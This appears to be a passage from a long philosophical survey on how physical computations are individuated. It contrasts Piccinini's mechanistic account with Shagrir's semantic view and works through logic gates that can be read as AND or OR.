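These conditions don't mention content, and a defender of the semantic view will say they are incomplete without it. Piccinini has two main arguments that content isn't needed.

Piccinini's 2004 draft of *Computation without Representation* appeals to how experts, namely computer designers and computability theorists, individuate computational states. In computability theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can and cannot do, a computation is a sequence of strings in which each string follows from the one before by an instruction. A letter must differ from other letters and be able to join them in a list, but it does not have to stand for anything. People usually interpret the letters, but two mathematicians who interpreted them differently could still agree on every step. Letters do not have to stand for anything in a physical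 machine either. Piccinini points out that someone could program a computer to alphabetize meaningless strings of letters.

This is strong evidence against the slogan "no computation without representation", but much weaker evidence against Shagrir, who uses content to decide which physical states to group together. Someone who picks up an unfamiliar circuit has only voltages, not the letters a mathematician is given at the start. Maley (2023) similarly says in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that the mathematical theory applies to a physical system only after someone has specified which physical states correspond to which computational states. Piccinini needs the functions of the parts to settle this, and computability theory doesn't cover what parts are for.

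His other argument starts from the fact that many ways of handling representations are not computations, such as painting a picture or recording a speech (the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples). A defender of the semantic view therefore has to say which ways are. If she says they are those that process strings by a rule sensitive to the type and order of the digits, she has described computation without mentioning content, so content looks redundant. As Piccinini writes in the book, "semantic individuation presupposes non-semantic individuation".

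The conclusion that content is redundant doesn't follow. Shagrir can accept that we need a non-semantic description and still deny that it is enough, because the adder has such a description under any grouping of its voltages.

In a review of *Physical Computation*, Michael Rescorla questions the argument's rejection of *primitivism*, the view that we may posit contents without explaining what they consist in. Piccinini objects that contents, unlike fermions and bosons, are not basic enough to be posited without explanation, and that primitivism conflicts with scientific practice. Rescorla replies that biologists use the term "virus" without a reductive analysis of it, and economists do the same with "interest rate". Perception researchers likewise say that a perceptual state represents a shape without first explaining what representing a shape consists in.

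Rescorla rejects the semantic account as a general theory, because a Turing machine can process meaningless digits. But he thinks Piccinini neglects content where it matters, because a computer can add numbers only if its states represent numbers, and we built computers partly to get sums. Piccinini can reply that the adder works on numerals, and that its usefulness for sums is a further fact. This disagreement is quite small for a circuit. Rescorla accepts that mechanistic descriptions are probably prior for artificial computers, and Piccinini accepts that we fully understand many computations only when we also consider what they represent.

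The gap is wider for minds. Rescorla says that current theories of perception and motor control make little use of descriptions that leave out both content and the physical medium. Piccinini's argument would at most show that content depends on something non-semantic, which might simply be the physiology of neurons. Rescorla also complains that the book contains no successful explanation of a mental process that fits its model. This seems fair, since Piccinini intends his account to apply to brains as well as laptops.

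### How much the mechanism explains

Shagrir's *Review of Physical Computation* asks what is mechanistic about the account. Digestive systems are mechanisms too, so being a mechanism does not distinguish computers from them. Teleological function excludes the weather, medium independence excludes cooking and digestion, and the need for a rule excludes random generators, but philosophers who aren't mechanists have used all three ideas. Shagrir adds that a mechanist could apparently replace the teleological function in Piccinini's definition with a semantic one, which would make the account both mechanistic and semantic.

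Piccinini reasonably calls his account mechanistic because computing systems are mechanisms with teleological functions, and because we explain their capacities by their parts and organisation. But Shagrir's point matters for the dispute about content because it means that the case for leaving content out rests on functions. Showing that the adder's parts are arranged in a certain way does not yet show that what its states stand for is irrelevant.

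It is also unclear how a computational explanation can be a complete mechanistic one, since a complete mechanistic explanation describes a system's structure and a computational explanation leaves out the medium. Earlier work by Piccinini and Carl Craver had described explanations in terms of functions as *sketches* of mechanisms, with the structural details still to be filled in, which made computational explanations look incomplete. In his 2015 book, Piccinini says that they can be complete, because a property such as being digital already has a structural side. Shagrir thinks this is on the right track but sees a remaining difficulty. We can explain an adder by going down to its gates because they are parts of it, but going from digits to voltages is a different kind of step, since a voltage is not part of the digit it implements.

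John Symons (2019) goes further in *Should Physical Computation be Understood Mechanistically?*, arguing that the idea of a mechanism is neither general nor fundamental enough to individuate computers. In the adder, we stop at gates because of the logic of the software that such machines run, so an abstract description of computation sets the lowest level and the mechanism doesn't explain it. If we go below the gates, we reach transistors, whose behaviour depends on fields and quantum effects that do not divide neatly into parts with definite properties. Engineers have to account for these effects as transistors shrink.

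Piccinini has a partial answer. He said in 2007 that analysing a gate does not help to explain what computing is, and he later added that a primitive component need not have parts. If that is right, he can say what the adder computes without explaining transistors mechanistically. But Symons quotes him as promising, in his 2015 book, a mechanistic explanation of an AND gate, and Symons's objection counts against that promise.

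Symons also distinguishes how we identify computers from what makes them computers. He grants that we identify them by their rules and functions, but says that a description of what a computer is need not mention either. The broken adder makes this hard to accept as a reading of Piccinini, because 010 would not be a wrong answer if the function were only a means of recognising the circuit.

### Locks, sprinklers and neurons

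Maley's main objection concerns medium independence. For example, an ordinary cylinder lock opens only if a key raises all its pins to the right heights. The input is a series of heights, the internal state is the setting of the pins, and the output is locked or unlocked. The rule depends on the heights and not on the key's colour or temperature, and the lock has the function of following it. So the lock meets Piccinini's conditions, and Maley thinks lawn sprinklers and bicycle gears do too.

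Medium independence can't come from a definition if brains are to have it, because nobody defined the rules that neurons follow. Real computers may have it by definition, since an engineer starts from an abstract rule that mentions only 0s and 1s and then builds something that follows it. If we instead find medium independence by examining a system's behaviour, locks have it too. Piccinini also can't simplify the account by dropping the requirement of a function, because hurricanes would then be candidates again.

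Maley also rejects the reasons that Piccinini and Bahar give for calling spikes medium-independent. They point out that spikes look much the same whether they come from the eye or the ear. He answers that this concerns what causes the spikes, not which of their properties the rule is sensitive to. They add that a silicon circuit could produce the same spikes. He replies that this shows only that spikes are multiply realisable, as are bottle openers, which can be made of different materials.

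*Computing Mechanisms* suggests a reply about locks. Piccinini grants that anything with two kinds of input and one logically related output can pass for a logic gate, and he accepts vagueness about such simple cases. More interesting computers have many components, each producing outputs that others can use as inputs. A lock's output is not a series of heights, so we cannot feed it into another lock. This reply is incomplete, because Piccinini also allows a computation's outputs to come from a different alphabet than its inputs. Still, it would not be a disaster if locks performed a trivial computation, since we could still use the account to identify that computation without appeal to content.

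Other critics doubt that brains are medium-independent. According to *The case against medium independence* (2024), medium independence is never the most efficient way to process information, because it leaves some of a material's capacity unused. Nervous systems must use energy very sparingly, so we should expect them to exploit the particular properties of their cells.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, finds a tension between medium independence and function. Whether a part serves a purpose depends on its physical properties, but what it computes is supposed to be independent of them. A voltage that drives a display is useful to us, while a gear in the same position in the circuit would drive nothing. This suggests that nothing has the function of computing as such, only more specific physical functions. A mechanist could answer that if an engineer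 replaced the whole device, including the display, the user would be just as well served. The device's function would then be to produce the right strings. This answer is plausible for adders, whose owners can buy a different model, but it less obviously works for brains, since an animal cannot exchange its neurons for relays.

### Whose purposes count

Piccinini objects to semantic accounts of ordinary computers because they make what a system computes depend on content that observers assign, when it should be a matter of fact. But the functions of artefacts seem to depend on people too. Symons observes that market demand dictates what most computers are for, and Maley says that the computers we make compute because we designed them to. Piccinini's own list of miscomputations includes cases where a machine fails to do what its designers, programmers or users intended.

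Suppose an engineer sets out to build a new type of adder, but forgets to include the first carry, and builds only one copy. It gives 010 for 11 and 01, just like the broken adder, but there are no working adders of the same type. On Piccinini's list, this is a miscomputation due to a design mistake. It seems that only the engineer's intention can make addition the circuit's function. If she had wanted it to compute *g*, the same circuit would have had no fault.

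The content of the engineer's intention is not the content of the circuit's states, though a defender of the semantic view might think that the intention brings content back into the account. A corkscrew is for pulling corks because of what people want, yet no part of it stands for anything. The engineer's intention needn't even be about numbers, since she might have copied the table of strings from a specification without realising that it was an addition table.

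A reader of Piccinini's 2015 summary raised a related objection, claiming that no program works without a human minder. Piccinini replied that there must be organisms with goals for the computation to contribute to, but that no outside mind has to interpret it. Otherwise a mind could compute only if another mind interpreted it, and so on without end. This reply works well for brains. It also works for an adder whose output opens a valve, since the valve opens whether or not anyone reads the string.

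A pocket calculator is a harder case. It contributes to a shopper's goals only because she takes the figures on the display to be an amount of money. So what the figures stand for partly explains why the calculator has its function, even though we can state that function as a rule about strings.

Whether this damages Piccinini's position depends on what we expect from individuation. If we only want to know what belongs in a correct description of the computation, the rule that takes 11 and 01 to 100 is enough, and it mentions no content. But Shagrir wants to know what makes one description correct when others also fit, and for the calculator, Piccinini's answer seems to depend partly on what the figures mean to the user.

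## A two-voltage gate that can be read as AND or as OR

When we traced 11 and 01 through the adding circuit, we took it for granted that a high voltage was a 1. We could just as well have made it a 0. Piccinini regards this as a change of notation, but the philosopher Mark Sprevak argued in 2010 that the choice helps to determine the computation and that it depends on content. His example is a gate whose output is high only if both of its inputs are high:

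| Input a | Input b | Output | With high as 1 | With high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The first three columns describe what the gate does physically. If 5 volts is 1, the gate returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. If 5 volts is 0, it returns 1 if at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Both readings fit the same gate because an output that is high only if both inputs are high is low if at least one input is low.

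Logicians call two functions *duals* if swapping every 0 and 1 in the table for one gives the table for the other. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf use duals to work out how often such cases arise. They trace an essentially similar example to the engineer Ralph Slutz in about 1950. Some functions are their own duals, such as NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. A NOT gate is still a NOT gate after we swap the labels. Of the sixteen functions that take two inputs, only four are their own duals, and each of these ignores one of its inputs. So every gate that uses both inputs has two readings. With five inputs, only one function in 65,536 is its own dual.

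Larger circuits can change in more surprising ways. If we swap the labels in the two-digit adder, the line that took 11 and 01 to 100 now takes 00 and 10 to 011. In binary, 0 and 2 have given 3. The same thing happens for every pair of inputs. If the voltages used to stand for *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, they now stand for 3 − *x*, 3 − *y* and 7 − (*x* + *y*), and

7 − (*x* + *y*) = (3 − *x*) + (3 − *y*) + 1.

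The adder has become a device that adds two numbers and then adds one more.

### Sprevak's two arguments

Sprevak argues that AND and OR are different computations, yet the gate's voltages are the same on both readings. If the gate computes only one of them, something besides the voltages must determine whether 5 volts is a 1 or a 0. He thinks what the voltage represents determines this. According to Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, Sprevak requires only that a state be about something, and no thinking agent has to be involved.

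Sprevak's other argument concerns what makes two devices compute the same function. Suppose one calculator takes in marbles and another takes in electrical signals, and both perform the same calculation. Their inputs have nothing physical in common that would explain why we call the calculations the same. Sprevak argues that we do so because the marbles and the signals represent the same things.

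Sprevak also imagines two machines that are alike inside, although one processes chess moves and the other predicts the stock market. We're inclined to say that they compute different functions, but also that in a sense they compute the same one. He can explain the first reaction because the machines' inputs and outputs represent different things, and the second because we could easily reinterpret the machines so that they computed the same function.

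Dewhurst replies that only the second reaction concerns computation. The two machines process digits in the same way, so they perform the same computation, and we think they differ because we have their uses in mind. The marble calculator and the electrical one perform the same computation only if their digits and processors are organised in a relevantly similar way. Two calculators could therefore give the same answer to every sum and still compute differently. This seems acceptable, since we already distinguish a calculator that adds column by column from one that looks up its answers. However, Dewhurst still has to say when two devices are organised similarly enough, and the gate makes this difficult.

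### Individuating the gate by its voltages

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation without representation*, accepts that nothing physical makes the gate an AND gate rather than an OR gate, but denies that this leaves its computation undetermined. Consider the gate's mirror image, whose output is low only if both inputs are low. We can use either device as an AND gate if we let high voltage stand for 1 in the first and 0 in the mirror image. But given one high and one low input, the first outputs a low voltage and the mirror image outputs a high one. We can therefore tell them apart without deciding what any voltage stands for, and Dewhurst thinks this is all we need to individuate computations. On his view, "AND" and "OR" are two logical descriptions of the single computation that the first gate performs.

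Dewhurst also connects the two gates to the same two inputs. Their outputs then have as many high voltages as the inputs, so we could use the gates to add by counting the 1s. (This would not be binary addition, because two 1s give 11, not 10.) If we swap the labels, the AND gate becomes the OR gate and vice versa, but together they still add. Dewhurst concludes that a physical system's computation is more basic than its logic, and he admits that many people will find this extremely counterintuitive.

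Dewhurst accepts it partly because he wants computation to be objective. He adapts Daniel Dennett's example of a vending machine that accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas, which have the same size, shape and weight. Either coin puts the machine into the same internal state, and which coin that state represents depends on things outside the machine, such as the country it is in. Dewhurst infers that the states of computing systems represent things only relative to an observer, and that a computation individuated by content would also be relative to an observer.

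This inference is premature. Whether a vending machine is in Panama is a matter of fact, so content can depend on a system's surroundings without depending on an observer. Dewhurst himself describes his case as only the beginning of an argument.

He also warns that it would be circular to explain how mental states get their content by citing computations in the brain, and then to say that this content determines which computations those are. This gives people who want such an explanation a good reason to identify computations without appeal to content, but it does not affect someone who explains content in some other way.

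### Gates that no longer compute the same thing

If we individuate computations by voltages, we must separate some devices that most people would group together. Fresco and colleagues point out that an AND gate working between 0 and 10 volts would then compute a different function from one working between 50 and 100 volts, and that neither would compute the same function as a hydraulic AND gate. Worse, some AND gates would compute the same function as some OR gates. Two copies of our gate would do so if one were in a device that treats high as 1 and the other in a device that treats high as 0.

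Engineering practice supports only part of Dewhurst's view. Engineers know that one component can serve as either an AND gate or an OR gate, and they call the two conventions positive and negative logic. They would not be surprised that two copies of a gate do the same thing under different names. But they also use a single diagram of 0s and 1s for gates that are built differently and run at different voltages. They need to know the voltages to connect the parts, but not to work out what the circuit will compute.

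Dewhurst distinguishes algorithmic from computational equivalence, so he could say that such gates carry out the same algorithm but perform different computations. This doesn't help much, because we would then need to know what makes two algorithms the same, and the answer could not mention particular voltages. His view also fits badly with medium independence, which Piccinini made part of the definition of computation. If a computation is defined partly by certain voltages, gears or water pipes could not carry it out.

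Dewhurst acknowledges that his view may have an even more extreme consequence, that no two devices ever perform the same computation, because no two are physically alike in every respect. He considers either accepting this, at the risk of reducing his view to absurdity, or letting experts decide which physical properties matter, as cardiologists presumably do when they compare two hearts. But circuit experts think that the 10-volt gate and the 100-volt gate do the same job.

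A more promising suggestion in his paper is that only properties the processors can detect are relevant. This explains why we can ignore a wire's colour or a slight difference between two high voltages. But it does not help us compare separate devices, because the first gate's responses do not determine whether its 5 volts and another gate's 100 volts are the same type of digit.

### Individuating by pattern or by context

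Coelho Mollo avoids some of this by individuating computations functionally. As Papayannopoulos and colleagues present his view, what a device computes depends on its most basic functional structure, the pattern in which types of input lead to types of output, whatever the types are made of. If we call the two types A and B, our gate outputs A when both inputs are A, and B otherwise. The 100-volt gate and the hydraulic gate have the same pattern, so they compute the same thing. Coelho Mollo agrees with Dewhurst that the choice between AND and OR is not a computational matter, and he allows that a gate's logical function may well depend on its surroundings or on content.

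The mirror image of our gate has this pattern too. It returns a low voltage for two low inputs and a high voltage otherwise, so we only have to let A be the low voltage. The three ways of individuating computations therefore give different results:

| Pair of gates | By voltages | By pattern | By truth values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of our gate, one with high as 1 and one with high as 0 | Same | Same | Different |
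| Our gate and a 100-volt version, both with high as 1 | Different | Same | Same |
| Our gate and its mirror image, both used as AND gates | Different | Same | Same |
| Our gate and its mirror image, both with high as 1 | Different | Same | Different |

Swapping the two gates in the last row would break a working circuit, so the pattern column looks mistaken there. But the pattern of the whole circuit distinguishes our gate from its mirror image. A voltage that counts as A for one gate has to count as A for the next, so we can't choose new letters for each gate separately. This seems to be the best version of the mechanist's reply, since it keeps Dewhurst's observation that we can tell the gates apart within one system but doesn't rely on his voltages. It still treats an isolated AND gate and an isolated OR gate as computationally alike, which some people will find hard to accept.

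In *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*, Fresco and Miłkowski (2019) look outside the gate to identify its computation. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that this account does not appeal to content. They say it agrees with Piccinini's that the computation depends on context, but differs in how it describes the interaction between a system and its environment.

To see how context might help, suppose a factory press has two buttons, each of which sends 5 volts to our gate when pressed, and the press comes down when the gate returns 5 volts. The press comes down only if both buttons are pressed, so we would naturally call the gate an AND gate. Suppose a copy of the gate is used in a burglar alarm. Each of two doors sends 5 volts while shut and 0 volts while open, and the alarm rings when the gate returns 0 volts. The alarm rings if either door is open, so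 we would naturally call this gate an OR gate.

But we could also say that the alarm stays silent only if both doors are shut, which makes the gate an AND gate again. The wiring does not determine whether ringing or silence counts as 1. A mechanist can answer that an alarm is for ringing. This has some force, though an alarm must also be able to stay silent to be useful.

Content doesn't obviously do better at settling which function the gate computes. Even if 0 volts stands for an open door and 5 volts for a shut one, we still don't know whether the gate computes OR for open doors or AND for shut ones. To settle that, one voltage would have to stand for *true* and the other for *false*, and it is hard to see what could give them those meanings except the notation of the person who drew the diagram. So the example gives Sprevak less support than it first seems to. The content that would distinguish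 AND from OR is mathematical content, in Egan's sense, and here it looks like little more than a convention.

### Living without an answer

Fresco and colleagues accept that there may be no fact about whether such a gate computes AND or OR, and they do not think this is a problem. They start with a *grounding function*, which lists a system's physical inputs with the resulting outputs. The choice of grounding function is a scientific hypothesis, so we can't make one up to fit a wall or a rock. A *labelling* replaces the physical quantities with symbols. If a grounding function has two labellings that are not logically equivalent, the system is *multiply specifiable*, and what it computes is indeterminate.

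They do think the indeterminacy makes some explanations incomplete. If a neuroscientist finds a cell that behaves like our gate, she can describe it as computing AND or as computing OR, and either description will correctly predict its behaviour. But if she explains an animal's behaviour by saying that the cell computes AND, she needs a reason for preferring AND that goes beyond the cell's own inputs and outputs.

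Their main example is a locust neuron that responds to objects on a collision course and usually triggers the insect's escape. Its three fields of incoming branches meet at a point where, on one description, the cell adds its inputs. If those inputs are logarithms of other quantities, the same process multiplies those quantities. A slide rule multiplies in the same way, and we also have to watch for this in neural networks that learn to add.

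Researchers can measure whether a signal in the locust's neuron varies with the logarithm of some quantity, such as the speed at which an image grows. So there may be a good reason to prefer one description of the neuron, even if there is none for the gate. A defender of the semantic view could say that the signal's relation to that quantity gives it its content, while a mechanist could treat the relation as part of the neuron's context.

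### Functional and interpretative indeterminacy

All these cases of relabelling leave the grouping of physical states alone. We never moved the boundary between high and low voltages when we turned AND into OR. Papayannopoulos and colleagues speak of *interpretative indeterminacy* when the labelling is open and of *functional indeterminacy* when the grouping is. (*Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* renames functional indeterminacy "abstract indeterminacy".)

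One of their examples, a device whose output voltage is the product of its two input voltages, has both kinds. If we treat voltages up to 0.5 volts as low and anything above that as high, the output is high only if both inputs are high. Inputs of 0.8 and 0.9 volts give 0.72, which is high, but 0.4 and 0.9 give 0.36, which is low. The device is then our gate again, and we can read it as AND or as OR. If we instead keep every voltage distinct, the device multiplies, and we can turn the multiplication into addition by reading the voltages as powers of some number. Going from a gate to a multiplier changes how we group the voltages, while going from AND to OR or from multiplication to addition changes how we label them.

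For two-valued functions, we can tell the two kinds apart by swapping 0 and 1 throughout one table. If this produces the other table, only the labels need to have changed. No such swap turns OR into exclusive or, which returns 1 if exactly one input is 1, so a device that computes both under different descriptions must allow two groupings. Either kind of indeterminacy can occur without the other. For example, a device might allow two groupings that each give a function that is its own dual, meaning that swapping the labels leaves it unchanged.

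Each kind also leads to absurd results without limits. Unrestricted grouping gives us Putnam's rock. With unrestricted labelling, Papayannopoulos and colleagues note, we can read a very simple machine as solving problems that no computer can solve. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose, though, that even numerals stand for the programs that stop and odd numerals for those that don't. A machine that checks the last digit of a numeral then gives the right answer every time. Nobody could use it, because we would have to know whether a program stops before we could write its numeral. It seems much better to say that the machine computes whether a numeral is even, and that the labelling connects even numerals to programs that stop.

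Piccinini goes further and denies that interpretative indeterminacy challenges his account at all. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* quotes him calling relabelling "a purely observer-dependent maneuver" that does not change how a system works. This seems right for the two-voltage gate. But the rival descriptions of Shagrir's gate with three voltage levels group the voltages differently, so a mechanist can't dismiss them as different names for the same states.

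## A three-voltage gate and the argument that content is needed

The gate with three voltage levels, which Shagrir calls P, has two input wires and one output wire. Each wire can carry a low voltage (0–3 volts), a medium voltage (4–6 volts) or a high voltage (7–10 volts). P's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. It makes no difference which input carries which voltage, so six rows describe everything P does:

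| Inputs | Output | Low and medium as 0, high as 1 | Low as 0, medium and high as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, medium | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, low | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, low | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If we group low with medium, P returns 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. If we group medium with high, P returns 1 if at least one input is 1, so it is an OR gate. Both readings label high as 1 and low as 0, so they differ only in whether medium counts as 0 or 1.

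Some gates compute the same function under both groupings. Shagrir's gate R returns a high voltage if both inputs are high, a low voltage if at least one is low, and a medium voltage otherwise. R is an AND gate whichever way we group the medium voltage. But if both inputs are medium, R takes 0 and 0 to 0 under one grouping and 1 and 1 to 1 under the other. So two groupings can assign different inputs and outputs to a single operation of a gate even when the gate computes the same function under both.

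### An adder that is also a pair of OR gates

Another of Shagrir's gates, Q, returns a high voltage if exactly one input is high, a low voltage if both are low, and a medium voltage otherwise. Q computes exclusive OR if we group low with medium, and OR if we group medium with high.

The philosopher Ned Block described a simple machine that adds two binary digits. It sends both digits to an AND gate, which gives the left-hand digit of the answer, and to an exclusive-or gate, which gives the right-hand digit. Shagrir builds this machine from P and Q. When both inputs are high, P returns a high voltage and Q returns a medium one. With medium as 0, the output is 1 and 0, which is binary for two, so the machine has added one and one. With medium as 1, the output is 1 and 1, which is what two OR gates would return. The two readings are available for every input:

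| Inputs | P | Q | As an adder | As two OR gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | Medium | 1 + 1 = 10 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
| High, medium | Medium | High | 1 + 0 = 01 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
| High, low | Medium | High | 1 + 0 = 01 | 1, 0 → 1, 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | Medium | 0 + 0 = 00 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
| Medium, low | Medium | Medium | 0 + 0 = 00 | 1, 0 → 1, 1 |
| Low, low | Low | Low | 0 + 0 = 00 | 0, 0 → 0, 0 |

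The groups in P and Q are unbroken ranges of voltage, unlike the warming rock's alternating degrees. Both readings hold for every pair of inputs, including pairs that nobody ever applies.

The gates' behaviour also rules out many readings. If we group low with high in P and leave medium by itself, two low inputs give a low output, but a low input and a high input give a medium output. Inputs that count as the same then lead to outputs that count as different, so this grouping gives us no table. There are also pairs of functions that no single gate could compute under two different groupings. For example, no gate could compute AND with medium as 0 and exclusive or with medium as 1, because given two high inputs it would have to return a high voltage for AND and a low voltage for exclusive or.

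Shagrir therefore claims much less than Putnam or Searle. He says that some physical systems implement more than one automaton at the same time, in the same place and with the same physical properties, which he calls *simultaneous implementation*. He allows that physical systems may often implement only one automaton of a given size.

### Larger circuits

Shagrir also claims that, for any automaton made of gates, we could build a device that implements both it and another automaton with as many gates and as much memory. The device might be expensive, but he thinks the laws of nature allow it and engineers could probably make it.

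The two readings can merge, and we might expect them to as we connect more gates. For example, if we connect a single wire to both inputs of P, the output always matches the input on either reading, because *a* AND *a* is *a*, and so is *a* OR *a*. Shagrir answers that a merger is extremely unlikely in a system with five or more such gates, and cites a proof by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf.

The theorem that Fresco and colleagues prove is a little different. It counts the inputs to a function, not the gates in a circuit, and it concerns swapping 0 and 1, not moving the medium voltage. In their sense, a function has no double reading only if it is its own dual. There are 2^(2^*n*) functions with *n* inputs, and 2^(2^(*n*−1)) of them are their own duals. The proportion without a double reading is therefore

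2^(2^(*n*−1)) / 2^(2^*n*) = 1 / 2^(2^(*n*−1)).

This formula gives the proportions we saw for the two-voltage gate and shows that double readings become more common as the number of inputs grows.

Fresco and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. They consider collections in which a single circuit represents each function together with its dual. By their formula, 60 per cent of the circuits in such a collection have a double reading if there are two inputs, and about 88 per cent if there are three. These figures count every function equally, but engineers and natural selection do not produce functions at random. For instance, a circuit of any size built entirely from NOT gates never has a double reading of this kind. Fresco and colleagues claim only that anyone who thinks double readings become rarer in larger systems now has to show why.

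This theorem doesn't establish how often circuits built from gates like P keep two distinct readings. Shagrir's argument doesn't depend on that frequency, though a neuroscientist might want to know it. He needs only one system that implements two automata, and the machine built from P and Q does so.

### The master argument

Shagrir uses such devices in his main argument for the semantic view, which he calls the *master argument*:

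1. A physical system might implement several automata at once.
2. When we classify systems by what they compute, we might go by one of these automata in one context and by another in a different context.
3. Something must therefore determine which automaton counts in a given context.
4. At least in part, the content of the system's states determines this.

He concludes that content helps to individuate computations.

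Shagrir supports premise 2 by comparing two machines. Suppose Ann adds numbers with the machine built from P and Q, while Ben uses a machine that works as an adder but not as a pair of OR gates. We would say that the two machines perform the same computation, and we wouldn't care that Ann's could also work as a pair of OR gates. Now suppose Ann starts using her machine for a task that requires a pair of OR gates. We would no longer say that the machines perform the same computation, although nothing inside either has changed.

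One could object that nothing further has to determine which automaton counts. If a piece of wood and a piece of metal have the same temperature, we can classify them together by temperature without any further fact that picks out temperature from their other properties. Shagrir agrees that the same is true of implementation, since both machines implement the adder. But if we can classify Ann's machine as a pair of OR gates and Ben's as an adder, then a machine can implement the adder without the adder being its computation. This answer won't persuade someone who thinks that Ann's machine always performs both computations and that she uses one at a time.

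Voltages can't determine which automaton counts, because both automata use the same voltages. Shagrir proposes grouping voltages by what they stand for. Suppose P belongs to a device that sorts fruit. If low and medium stand for apples and high stands for oranges, P computes AND. If low stands for apples and medium and high stand for oranges, it computes OR. If moving the device to new surroundings made its medium voltage stand for oranges instead of apples, its computation would change. As with the calculator's digits, changing what the voltages stand for without changing how they are grouped would not change the computation.

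When two automata have the same inputs and outputs and differ only in their internal states, Shagrir looks at the content of those states. Suppose one automaton treats a range of voltages as a single state, while the other divides it in two. We should prefer the automaton that divides the range if the two parts stand for different things, and the one with the single state if they stand for the same thing.

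On this view, even specific content, such as apples and oranges, helps determine which mathematical function a system computes. Egan denies this because she regards such content as a *gloss*, a commentary on the computational theory that is not part of it. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* points out that if content is a gloss, then on Shagrir's view the computational description is partly a gloss too.

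The master argument directly concerns only systems whose states have content. Shagrir has other reasons for thinking that systems without content don't compute. In his view, a vending machine implements an automaton but computes nothing unless somebody gives its states content.

Shagrir notes in *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2020) that his critics accept simultaneous implementation and reject only the conclusion he draws from it. Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo reject premise 2 because they think a system's computation is always something more basic than AND or OR. Piccinini accepts the first three premises but rejects premise 4 because he thinks functions can play the role Shagrir gives to content. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation*, by Nir Fresco, Marc Artiga and Marty Wolf, rejects premise 4 for a similar reason but appeals to a wider range of functions.

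Fresco and colleagues resist the step to premise 3 because they accept that there may be no fact about what a system computes. They speculate that brains could benefit from this indeterminacy, since one group of neurons might serve several purposes if different neighbouring mechanisms used different computations that it performs. They give no evidence that brains work this way.

### A more basic computation

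A critic of premise 2 can say that P computes neither AND nor OR. If we write A for high, B for medium and C for low, P returns A for two As, C for two Cs and B otherwise. This table describes P's *maximal automaton*, which is an automaton P implements that doesn't follow from any more complex automaton P implements. AND and OR both follow from the maximal automaton, so perhaps we never have to choose between them.

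Coelho Mollo individuates P by this pattern, whatever physical states realise it, and Dewhurst individuates P by the voltages themselves. Shagrir also mentions Marcin Miłkowski's suggestion that the computation is the whole set of automata a system implements.

Anderson and Piccinini's robust mapping account, which requires physical and computational states to be equally informative, seems to lead to the same three-valued table. If we treat P's three voltage ranges as its physical states, both the AND and OR readings fail this requirement. On the AND reading, a low output shows that both inputs were 0, but an output of 0 does not. On the OR reading, a high output shows that both inputs were 1, but an output of 1 does not. The three-valued table meets the requirement. So the account seems to remove the choice between AND and OR, but only if we accept that P's computation has three values.

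Shagrir answers with an example. Suppose a factory makes a batch of sensors that all detect something by implementing the same automaton. We would say that they perform the same computation. If we later found that some also implement a second automaton and others a third, we wouldn't change our minds, because they would all still sense in the same way. On the more basic view, however, they would have been performing different computations all along.

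He also worries that, on this view, hardly any two systems would perform the same computation. If one P gate turned out to respond differently to 0–1 volts and 1.5–3 volts, it would have a different maximal automaton from the others. The problem is worse for analog devices, which can respond to far smaller differences. Coelho Mollo accepts that a device with three stable states never performs the same computation as one with two, and thinks this is the right result because the extra state makes the device more versatile. The devices can still share a logical function such as AND, but he doesn't count this as sharing a computation.

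Suppose P helps a sensor do its job by working as an AND gate. We would explain the sensor just as we would one with an ordinary AND gate, without mentioning the third voltage level. On Coelho Mollo's view, this explanation is apparently not computational. Shagrir objects that scientists routinely call such explanations computational. For example, vision scientists explain edge detection by the mathematical function the visual system computes, whether or not the neurons also have some more detailed structure.

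Dewhurst suggests that experts could decide which physical properties matter when we compare devices. Shagrir asks which computational properties they could choose from. If a device's basic structure is its only computational property, then two sensors with different structures share no computational property, whatever experts decide. If each device also has simpler computational properties, such as implementing AND, then experts can classify devices by one of these and ignore the rest, which is the claim in premise 2.

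Shagrir seems right that we sometimes classify devices by AND and ignore everything else they do. But a mechanist can accept this without much damage to her position. She can say that two sensors share AND the way the wood and the metal share a temperature, and that we mention the property that explains what interests us. Accepting it grants Shagrir premise 2 but doesn't bring in content. He recognises this himself when he says that this part of the dispute is about how basic a computation has to be.

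### What the output does

Piccinini agrees with Shagrir that something outside a device helps determine which computation it performs, but he thinks the device's interaction with its surroundings is enough. The relevant surroundings might include the keyboard and display for an artificial computer, or sensory receptors and muscle fibres for a brain.

Suppose P controls a robot arm that moves when the output is high and stays still when it is low or medium. The arm responds to low and medium in the same way, which is a reason to group them together and say that P computes AND. We can give this reason without mentioning what any voltage stands for.

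Shagrir replies by changing the arm. The arm now stays still when P's output is low, moves a moderate distance when the output is medium, and a long way when it is high. P computes OR if a moderate movement counts as moving, and AND if it doesn't. He argues that we can't settle this by setting a minimum distance, because a different arm might do the same job with different distances. We also can't settle it by looking for the automaton that fits, because each way of counting movements fits one of the two automata.

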